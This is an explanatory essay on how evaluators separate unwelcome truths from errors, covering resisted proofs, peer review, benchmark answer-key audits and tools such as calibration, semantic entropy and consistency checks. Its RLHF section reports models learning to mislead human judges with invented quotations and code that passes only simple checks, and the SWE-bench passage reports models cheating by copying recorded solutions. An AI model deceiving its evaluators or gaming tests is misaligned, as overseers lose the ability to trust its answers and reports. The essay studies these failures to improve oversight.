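### Heegner's discounted proof

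Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If we allow the square root of −5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Systems of this type are called imaginary quadratic fields, and Carl Friedrich Gauss knew of nine in which factorisation is still unique. The question of whether there was a tenth became known as the class number one problem.

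Kurt Heegner, a radio engineer and private scholar in Berlin, published a proof in 1952 that there is no tenth imaginary quadratic field with class number one. According to *Alan Baker* (2020), some accepted the proof early on, but mathematicians then widely discounted it. Heegner had relied on a textbook that stated some results with incomplete proofs, and readers thought his argument had a gap. He died in 1965, before anyone showed otherwise.

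Alan Baker and Harold Stark published their own proofs in 1966 and 1967. Baker used a quite different technique, while Stark used the same functions as Heegner. *A Modular Curve of Level 9 and the Class Number One Problem* (Baran, 2008) recounts how Stark and Max Deuring independently repaired the "supposed gap" in 1969. Heegner's proof, by then 17 years old, had been essentially correct all along. *The Heegner–Stark theorem and Stark–Heegner points* (Caeiro and Darmon, 2025) credits him with the theorem alongside Baker and Stark.

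The new proofs showed that Heegner's theorem was true, but not that his proof was sound, since a bad argument can reach a true conclusion. Someone still had to examine the alleged gap in his proof. An evaluator of an AI's proof can also face two separate questions, whether the theorem is true and whether the proof is sound. If a different proof confirms the theorem, people can use the result, but they still don't know whether to trust the model's reasoning elsewhere.

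### De Branges and the Bieberbach conjecture

Unlike Heegner, the Purdue University mathematician Louis de Branges had made mistakes that experts remembered. In 1964, he announced a proof of a well-known conjecture about invariant subspaces, and the proof was wrong. Twenty years later, he said he had proved another well-known conjecture, the Bieberbach conjecture.

The conjecture concerns functions that transform a disc without sending two points to the same place. Each can be written as a series, z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …, and in 1916 Ludwig Bieberbach guessed that the size of each coefficient aₙ is at most n. By 1972, mathematicians had proved this only up to the sixth coefficient, and several had published false proofs. Purdue News' *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* (1984) says that most people expected to find a subtle error in the Purdue professor's proof too.

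De Branges had reduced the conjecture to a particular inequality. In February 1984, his colleague Walter Gautschi tested the inequality on a computer, far enough to confirm the conjecture for the first 25 coefficients. But the conjecture covers infinitely many coefficients, and Ramanujan's formula for the primes would also have passed a test on small cases. Gautschi then asked Richard Askey in Wisconsin what was known about the inequality. Askey and George Gasper had already proved it in 1976, for unrelated reasons.

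The rest of the argument still needed checking, and on a visit to the Soviet Union de Branges presented it to a seminar in Leningrad. Its members included I. M. Milin, who had proposed a stronger conjecture that de Branges also claimed to have proved. The group went through the argument in five long evening sessions in April and May and, to their surprise, found it convincing. Two members wrote reports confirming it, and the seminar helped turn it into a 21-page paper. FitzGerald and Pommerenke (1985) simplified the proof further, and another mathematician found a different proof in 1990.

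In 2004, de Branges announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, but mathematicians did not accept it. Brian Conrey and Xian-Jin Li had already shown that conditions in an earlier version of his approach do not hold for the zeta function. De Branges revised his argument repeatedly, but no group of specialists endorsed it as the Leningrad seminar had endorsed his proof of the Bieberbach conjecture.

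His record would have misled evaluators both times, since it counted against a correct proof in 1984 and included a famous success by 2004. The 1984 proof won people over because they could check its parts separately. One part was a known theorem, and the specialists best able to find a mistake in the rest had looked and found none. The proof also became shorter as more people understood it, which would be surprising if it had depended on a hidden error.

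### How well do journals and funders judge new work?

To learn how often evaluators reject good work, researchers can't rely on famous cases and need records of everything the evaluators saw, including what they turned down.

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited of the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published. Editors had turned down 12 of those 14 without sending them to reviewers.

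The journals' failure to accept any of the top 14 papers doesn't show that they were biased against the very best work. They accepted only 62 of the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published, and picking 62 at random would also have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The result gives no sign that the journals could recognise the very best papers, but their judgements were useful on the whole, because manuscripts with better reviews went on to receive more citations.

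*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* also found that rejection predicted fewer citations. Papers that one journal had rejected later received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually took them. An editor's quick decision deserves less weight than a full review, though. In a test described in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, several editors of one journal independently screened the same submissions, and their agreement was modest.

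Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment at a US medical school, which invited short research proposals on a group of related diseases. 142 researchers each scored 15 proposals, chosen at random from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than evaluators whose work was furthest away.

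Because the assignment was random, we can be fairly confident that expertise caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of a proposal's faults. An expert's harsh verdict may then be well informed, but it isn't directly comparable with an outsider's kinder one.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that a little novelty raised a proposal's score, and only the most novel fifth or so scored lower. They measured novelty by how many of a proposal's pairs of medical subject terms had never appeared together in the literature. They favour the explanation that evaluators misjudge ideas outside their experience, but they could not randomise novelty, and they acknowledge that very novel projects may be worse on average.

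Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, counted citations over 15 years to 661,643 papers published in 2001. They measured each paper's novelty by checking whether it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and called it highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its field.

Compared with papers that made no new combinations, highly novel ones had 57% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1% in their field, but also 15% higher odds of being in the least-cited tenth rather than in the middle. In the first couple of years, they were less likely than other papers to be highly cited. After 15 years, they were more likely to be highly cited in other fields but had no significant advantage in their own. They also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower, other things being equal.

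None of these studies measures truth, since a false paper can attract thousands of citations and a proposal is neither true nor false. Still, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar work contains more of both extremes.

### Why the remembered cases mislead

If experts resist false ideas as often as true ones, then pointing to Semmelweis, as people often do, is no defense of a rejected idea. A simple calculation shows how much the choice of examples can distort our view.

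Suppose people make 10,000 claims that contradict the experts, and 100 of them are true. Experts resist 90 of the true claims and 9,405 (95%) of the 9,900 false ones. A resisted claim then has about a 0.95% chance of being true, compared with 1% for all the claims, so resistance is almost no evidence either way. Now suppose that popular histories include half of the resisted truths and one in 500 of the resisted errors, or 45 truths and about 19 errors. Anyone who learned only from these histories would conclude that a resisted claim has about a 70% chance of being true.

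The errors we remember are unusual too. N-rays and cold fusion became famous because respected scientists announced them and others briefly believed them, while most false proofs never gain that much support. Rejected truths that nobody rediscovered don't appear in any history. We therefore can't use the cases in this section to estimate how often resisted claims are true. They are more useful for showing which kinds of evidence the true claims had and the false ones lacked.

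### What did tell them apart

The most useful evidence came from tests that the claimant did not control. Many friendly witnesses reported seeing Blondlot's N-rays, but the effect disappeared as soon as someone tested whether the observers' readings depended on the apparatus. Poisson and the Leningrad seminar both looked for errors in someone else's theory, and their failure to find any was stronger evidence than praise from supporters. The best tests also looked for a result that would be unlikely if the claim were false, such as a planet in a particular patch of sky.

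Real effects also tended to become clearer as methods improved. Larger quasicrystals gave better evidence of the forbidden symmetry, whereas the evidence for cold fusion weakened when laboratories measured more carefully. In mathematics, the nearest equivalent is that other mathematicians can repair a sound proof, shorten it or reach the same theorem by another route. This happened with Heegner's proof and with de Branges's proof of the Bieberbach conjecture.

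These patterns come from a handful of cases chosen with hindsight, so we can't estimate a likelihood ratio for any of them. Passing a good test also didn't guarantee acceptance. The death rates in Vienna were strong evidence by the end of 1848, but doctors who wanted a mechanism before they would accept handwashing went on rejecting it for decades. They could have tried it in their own wards without settling what the particles were.

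## How often do evaluators mark correct AI answers wrong, and wrong ones right?

We can't calculate a rate of misjudgement from the historical cases, but we can come much closer with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Testers can keep every answer they mark wrong, so experts can later check whether the answer or the answer key was mistaken.

### Errors in the answer keys

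FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them for Epoch AI, a research organisation. OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of the set. Epoch marks a model's answer by comparing it with a key.

In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, a finding that would have been unwelcome to the people who wrote them. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350 and a larger share than the AI-assisted review had flagged. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical".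 Every model's score went up, but their ranking stayed much the same.

Coding benchmarks run a model's program against a set of automatic checks, all of which it must pass. SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks based on real bug reports, and three engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

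In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the checks required details that the task description never mentioned. One set of checks required a function called "get_annotation", so a program that fixed the bug but gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the checks tested features that the description had not asked for. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the true share is probably higher because the engineers did not re-examine the other 362 tasks.

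OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

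Some of these faults let wrong answers through. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the checks covered too little, so an incomplete program could pass. Leading models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks these models passed must make up at least 10% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were cheating by copying solutions from the projects' recorded history.

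OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail. But in the first audit it also reported that its models had seen some of the answers during training, which makes their scores less impressive.

### Three audits of one exam

Estimates of an answer key's error rate also depend on what the auditors count as an error. Three groups have audited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists in many fields wrote to test AI models, and their results were quite different.

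FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, used human review and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. The exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

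The exam's creators then did their own audit. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that experts disagreed with the answer key at a rate of 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one expert's dissent is enough to count as disagreement.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) were much stricter in *HLE-Verified*. They approved only 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain. Two independent teams of experts proposed each revision, and a third group made the final choice. Some revisions fixed only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers.

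One of the wrong answers in the key concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast model drafts text and a slower model accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The key's answer was less than 100% of the time, because chips can round numbers differently in the two steps. But in theory the rate is exactly 100%, so a model that answered from the theory would have been marked wrong.

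On the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Part of that gain may be circular, because the auditors used answers from leading models to help find suspicious questions and sometimes to suggest repairs. If the experts relied on those suggestions, the new answer key would favour models that answer similarly to the ones consulted. Kim and colleagues found this kind of bias when they used one model's answers to grade the others.

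### How likely is a rejected answer to be right?

These percentages do not give the chance that a model is right when the key marks it wrong. OpenAI's first audit began with tasks that a model often failed, where faulty keys are more common. Audits of randomly chosen questions on easier material find far fewer. For *Healthy LLMs* (2025), a benchmark on British public health guidance, reviewers read a random sample of 800 questions and estimated that 5.5% were invalid or ambiguous. In most of those, a second option was as good as the official one.

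*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reviewed questions that nearly all of 21 models got wrong and questions that all of them got right. It withheld 21 of the 380 questions from scoring. It notes that when nearly every model disagrees with the answer key, the question may be hard or the key may be wrong. However, the reviewers came from the group that wrote the questions, and they may have known who wrote each one.

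Even with a fairly good answer key, most of the answers marked wrong can be right. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 5% of them. Suppose also that a model is equally accurate on every kind of question and never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

| Model's true accuracy | Answers marked wrong | Of those, actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 430 | 30 (7%) |
| 90% | 145 | 45 (31%) |
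| 99% | about 60 | about 50 (83%) |

The 90% model gives 95 wrong answers to the 950 questions with a sound key. It is also marked wrong on all 50 questions with a bad key, even though it answers 45 of them correctly. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the errors in the key remain, so a rejection is much weaker evidence against a very accurate model than against a mediocre one.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics*, come closest to measuring these error rates directly. Physicists examined apparent failures on six physics benchmarks and decided whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault. On four of the six, they looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. On the three benchmarks based on existing exercises and exams, they attributed only 4 of 152 apparent failures to the model.

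The model wasn't necessarily right the other 148 times, because a question that leaves out a necessary assumption may have no right answer. The clear cases of a right answer marked wrong are the ones the physicists attributed to the grader. For example, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. These are equal, but an automatic grader that compares how expressions are written gave the model zero. Grader errors caused most of the failures on two of the three benchmarks. On the third, UGPhysics, they caused only 3 of the 22 failures, while faulty questions or keys caused 18.

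The physicists could see an AI's preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them, although a third reviewer settled disagreements.

The corrected scores in the same study also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79%, but the auditors also reduced the set from 202 questions to 116. If the model had got none of the 86 removed questions right, removing them would alone have raised its score to about 82%. A benchmark in condensed matter theory gives better evidence, because the auditors kept 49 of the 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. The model's score on it rose from 61% to 87%, though some of that improvement may have come from clearer questions rather than from correct answers that had been marked wrong.

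### What doctors do with an AI's advice

Unlike an answer key, a human judge can change their mind after reading an AI's reasoning. Several medical trials have tested whether people with access to an AI do as well as the AI does alone.

The best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), is already old by AI standards. It had 50 doctors diagnose patients from written case descriptions. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But the researchers gave GPT-4 each complete case with a carefully written prompt, while the doctors asked it whatever they liked. Some of the gap may therefore come from doctors asking poor questions rather than dismissing good answers.

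It is easier to see people discounting advice in an earlier radiology experiment, where the AI's estimate appeared next to each X-ray. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that the estimates did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight relative to their own readings. They also treated the two as independent evidence, even though both came from the same image.

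Later results are mixed. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors cases that required decisions about treatment and care. The doctors who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those who could not, and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

Members of the public did much worse. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group. Many users didn't give the model important details, and even when it suggested the right condition, they often left it out of their final answer.

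These trials show that people given a more accurate adviser won't necessarily answer as accurately as the adviser does. All the trials used models much older than those in the physics audit, so the scores don't show how today's models would compare with doctors.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

People also approve wrong answers, and training can make this more common. Developers usually tune a model on human ratings with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second model to predict the ratings, then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

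In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model on human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who judge its answers. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Other people, working without a time limit, had already established the correct answers. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own examples.

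The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers. To see whether wrong answers had become more convincing, Wen and colleagues looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
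|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings from a chatbot website | 46.7% | 70.2% |

In the programming task, evaluators approved wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often. On the first version of the reading task, their overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented quotations and consistent but untrue arguments. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

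The programming result also shows how this can happen without anyone rewarding deception. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators usually tried only two or three simple examples, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest checks in the official set. That reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, compared with only 0.49 for actual correctness. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones, and many evaluators accepted them.

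The two models had about 7 billion parameters each and the judges worked quickly, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models or to experts with more time. But experts will also lack the time or knowledge to fully check a long argument at the edge of their field.

### What raters' mistakes teach a model

Raters can make many mistakes and still train a model in the right direction. Let α be the share of true answers that raters reject, and β the share of false answers that they approve. A true answer then earns approval with probability 1 − α and a false one with probability β, so truth earns more reward on average only if

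α + β < 1

Suppose raters reject 10% of true answers and approve 30% of false ones. They then approve true answers 90% of the time, three times as often as false ones. Training still works, though less efficiently than with perfect raters.

Suppose that most raters share a mistaken belief. On that subject they might approve only 30% of true answers but 80% of the false answers that match that belief, so the model learns to give the false answer. Hiring more raters with the same belief wouldn't help.

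Persuasive errors can have the same effect even where evaluators have no belief about the answer. In the reading task, evaluators approved 65% to 70% of the wrong answers after training. At that rate, they would approve wrong answers more often than true ones on any subject where they rejected more than about 30% to 35% of the true ones. This is most likely with unfamiliar truths, because evaluators can't recognise them.

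The model's ratings would improve during such training whether or not it knows the true answer, so its developers might see the change as progress.

A faulty answer key can have the same effect as a biased rater. In OpenAI's first coding audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden checks required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not ask for. The model added it after writing in its reasoning that a later version of the software might have such a parameter. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model remembered the published software. If so, the model passed partly because it knew what the hidden checks required.

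### Not understanding and not wanting to accept

An evaluator may reject a true answer because they did not understand it, or because they understood it but did not want to accept it. More time, a clearer explanation or a second model arguing the other side in a debate might help an evaluator who did not understand, but one who dislikes the conclusion could use the extra time to look for an excuse to reject it.

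Mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI proofs of problems whose human solutions were not yet public. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* notes that they had two days, while an ordinary proof may spend half a year or more in review. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, but some proofs were so close to that line that the final scores remained slightly uncertain. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some correct proofs were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. The graders took that time, but a hurried reviewer might well have rejected the same proofs.

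There is also evidence that people distrust advice because it comes from an AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people medical advice and varied only the label saying who had written it. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI had been involved. Because only the label changed, difficulty in understanding the advice can't explain the difference.

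But distrust of a source differs from motivated scepticism, which means judging evidence more harshly because its conclusion is unwelcome. Someone who knows that chatbots make things up has good reason to be more careful with their advice. The radiologists may have been defending their own judgement, or they may not have known how accurate the AI was.

The trials described here show that people underuse correct AI advice and sometimes distrust it because of its source. None of them measured how often people reject a correct answer because they don't want it to be true. That would require giving people equally good AI arguments for conclusions they like and conclusions they dislike, then comparing how often they reject the sound ones.

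## Can the model's confidence, consistency or internal states show that it knows?

An evaluator who can't rely on their own reaction to a claim can examine the model instead. If a model behaved differently when it knew something than when it was making something up, that difference would help separate unwelcome truths from hallucinations, even for claims nobody could check. The easiest thing to examine is the model's stated confidence.

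### How well does stated confidence match accuracy?

Testers often grade a model's stated confidence with the Brier score. For each answer, they take the probability the model gave, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average over all the answers, and lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Overstating confidence makes the expected score worse. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.21 when it gives its confidence as 70% and 0.25 when it gives 90%.

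ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score to compare 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for a fact that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each question had four options, so guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would give a score of 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Five of the 15 scored worse than 0.1875, so they would have done better to guess and admit it.

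A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got a Brier score of 0.105 (lower is better), despite answering only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 82.7%. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as well-judged confidence. Gemini would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time, and the volunteer would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%. The volunteer improved on this baseline much more than Gemini did, which suggests a better sense of which answers were right. But this was one person on a small test, and the leading models lost points on the unknowable questions because they guessed right more often than their stated confidence implied.

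The same models were far too confident on questions at the edge of human expertise. In Scale AI's February 2026 results for *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46% and a calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34% and a calibration error of 46%.

The exam itself accounts for some of that gap. Its creators kept questions that earlier models had failed, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer, and the answer key contains mistakes. But if 15% of the key's answers are wrong, roughly as the creators' audit suggested, correcting them would raise a model's accuracy by at most 15 points, which would leave most of the gap.

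*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern within a single test with four levels of difficulty. The models became more overconfident as the questions got harder. This is a problem for evaluators, because the claims that people can't check are usually hard ones. Stated confidence was a better guide in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In five of them, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 in the other models.

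A model's confidence can correlate with its accuracy without being well calibrated. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, and 40% of the time when it is 85%. Its confidence rises with its accuracy but is much too high in both cases. An evaluator who knows the model's record on similar questions can correct for this, but there is no such record for a new kind of question.

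Training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalised confident mistakes. Afterwards, it gave low confidence to most of its wrong answers, and its reasoning was no less accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models begin such training with their stated confidence bunched in a narrow range, so they rarely try other values that could be rewarded. Before the reward-based training, the researchers therefore had the model attempt questions repeatedly, used those attempts to set confidence targets, and taught it to state them. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

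Developers must know which answers were right to reward justified confidence, so they have to train the model on questions that someone can already check. Nobody can directly measure whether the improvement extends to questions that nobody can check yet. Even perfect calibration would not identify individual errors. When a perfectly calibrated model gives claims 90% confidence, one in ten of them is false, and the model states the same confidence in all of them.

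### Asking the same question again

A model that is making up an answer may make up a different one next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a test. The paper reserves "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate them. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might give the correct answer, KRAS G12C, on one attempt and KRAS G12D on the next.

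The test has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. A language model can do the grouping.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, gives the simple version of the formula:

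H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose six of ten answers give G12C, three give G12D and one gives some other protein. The shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy, which totals about 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, about 2.30 nats.

If the model learned a false statement from its training text and repeats it all ten times, the answers form one group with a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the entropy is zero. A true answer repeated ten times also scores zero, so semantic entropy can't separate a consistent falsehood from the truth. Farquhar and colleagues say that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

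Tests of semantic entropy covered 30 combinations of models and question sets, with questions on trivia, biology and simple mathematics. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Entropy computed from the exact wording scored only 69%, because it treats different phrasings of one answer as disagreement. A classifier trained to recognise errors from the network's internal state also scored 69%, and it did worse when the new questions came from a different source than its training questions.

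Grouping the answers can go wrong. One model's answers sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and sometimes just as 1998. The method put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm. Long passages need more work, because each one the model generates may contain different facts. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to the model. This was better at finding false claims than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

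The models in these experiments are now several generations old, but researchers still use semantic entropy. In 2026, Gorbett and Jana reported that it detected errors better than their own method, which measures how improbable an answer is according to a second model, but required ten to a hundred times as much computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) needs less computation because it estimates the entropy from the network's internal state instead of generating more answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to individual claims. It generates 25 more responses to the same prompt and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. A claim that all 25 repeat would again score zero, whether or not it was true.

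High semantic entropy also doesn't show that a particular answer is wrong. It is calculated for the question as a whole, so every answer in the sotorasib example gets the same 0.90, including the six correct ones. Suppose a model solves a very hard problem correctly once in ten attempts and gives nine different wrong solutions otherwise. The entropy is then as high as it can be, and an evaluator who discards high-entropy answers will discard the correct one too. This may often happen to correct answers at the limit of a model's ability.

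### Forecasts that cannot all be right

An evaluator can ask a model several related questions, instead of repeating one, and see whether the answers fit together. Suppose a model had given Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. The evaluator can tell this before any match is played and without knowing how good the teams are, but can't tell which forecast is wrong.

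Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this kind of test for models that know more than their evaluators. The evaluator needs a rule for how the true answers must be related when the questions are related in a given way. Fluri and colleagues applied four such rules to forecasts by two OpenAI models. The table shows how often each model's forecasts broke a rule badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

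| What the forecasts should satisfy | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals and records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 40% and event B a probability of 50%. It also says that A has a 60% chance if B happens, and that B has a 30% chance if A happens. The probability that both happen is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, when calculated from B, but 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, when calculated from A. The four numbers can't all be right, so the model has broken the last rule.

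Randomness in the models' answers does not explain most of this. When Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times, they got less than a fifth as many bad violations as when they reworded it.

Chess provides the best evidence that consistency checks can expose mistakes in a system far stronger than its examiners. The program Leela Chess Zero plays better than any human and rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, turning the board round doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues used checks like this to find mistakes that a beginner could recognise. When they turned round 200,000 positions, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or roughly 180 positions. In another check, on a position from a master-level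 game, Leela estimated a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but its estimate fell to zero after that move was played.

Serious failures in chess were rare, and they became rarer when Leela had more search time. An algorithm designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Stronger models may therefore need more targeted testing.

Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. A model that gave every event a 50% chance under all conditions would pass the tests of negation, rewording and Bayes' rule without knowing anything about the world. Training a model to pass may not make it more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its rate of serious violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for the negation rule but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for reworded questions. They regard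 this as only slight evidence, and the violation rates of such old models are weak evidence about current ones.

Consistency checks are still useful for testing an unwelcome claim. An evaluator can ask the model about the claim's consequences in separate conversations, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another, and then compare the answers. A contradiction gives the evaluator a reason to doubt the claim that doesn't depend on disliking it. If the answers are consistent, the claim may be true, or it may belong to a coherent set of mistakes.

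### Looking for truth inside the network

A model's answers might not reflect everything it has learned. Information that it holds internally and may not report is called *latent knowledge*. When a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a *probe*, usually a simple weighted sum of those numbers, to predict some property of the sentence. If activations differ systematically between true and false sentences, a probe might detect whether the model represents a claim as true, regardless of how it answers.

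Training a probe usually requires labelled examples, so people have to know which sentences are true. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with a method called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. Exactly one of them is true, even if nobody knows which.

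The probe gives probability p⁺ to the yes statement and p⁻ to the no statement. Training adjusts it to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

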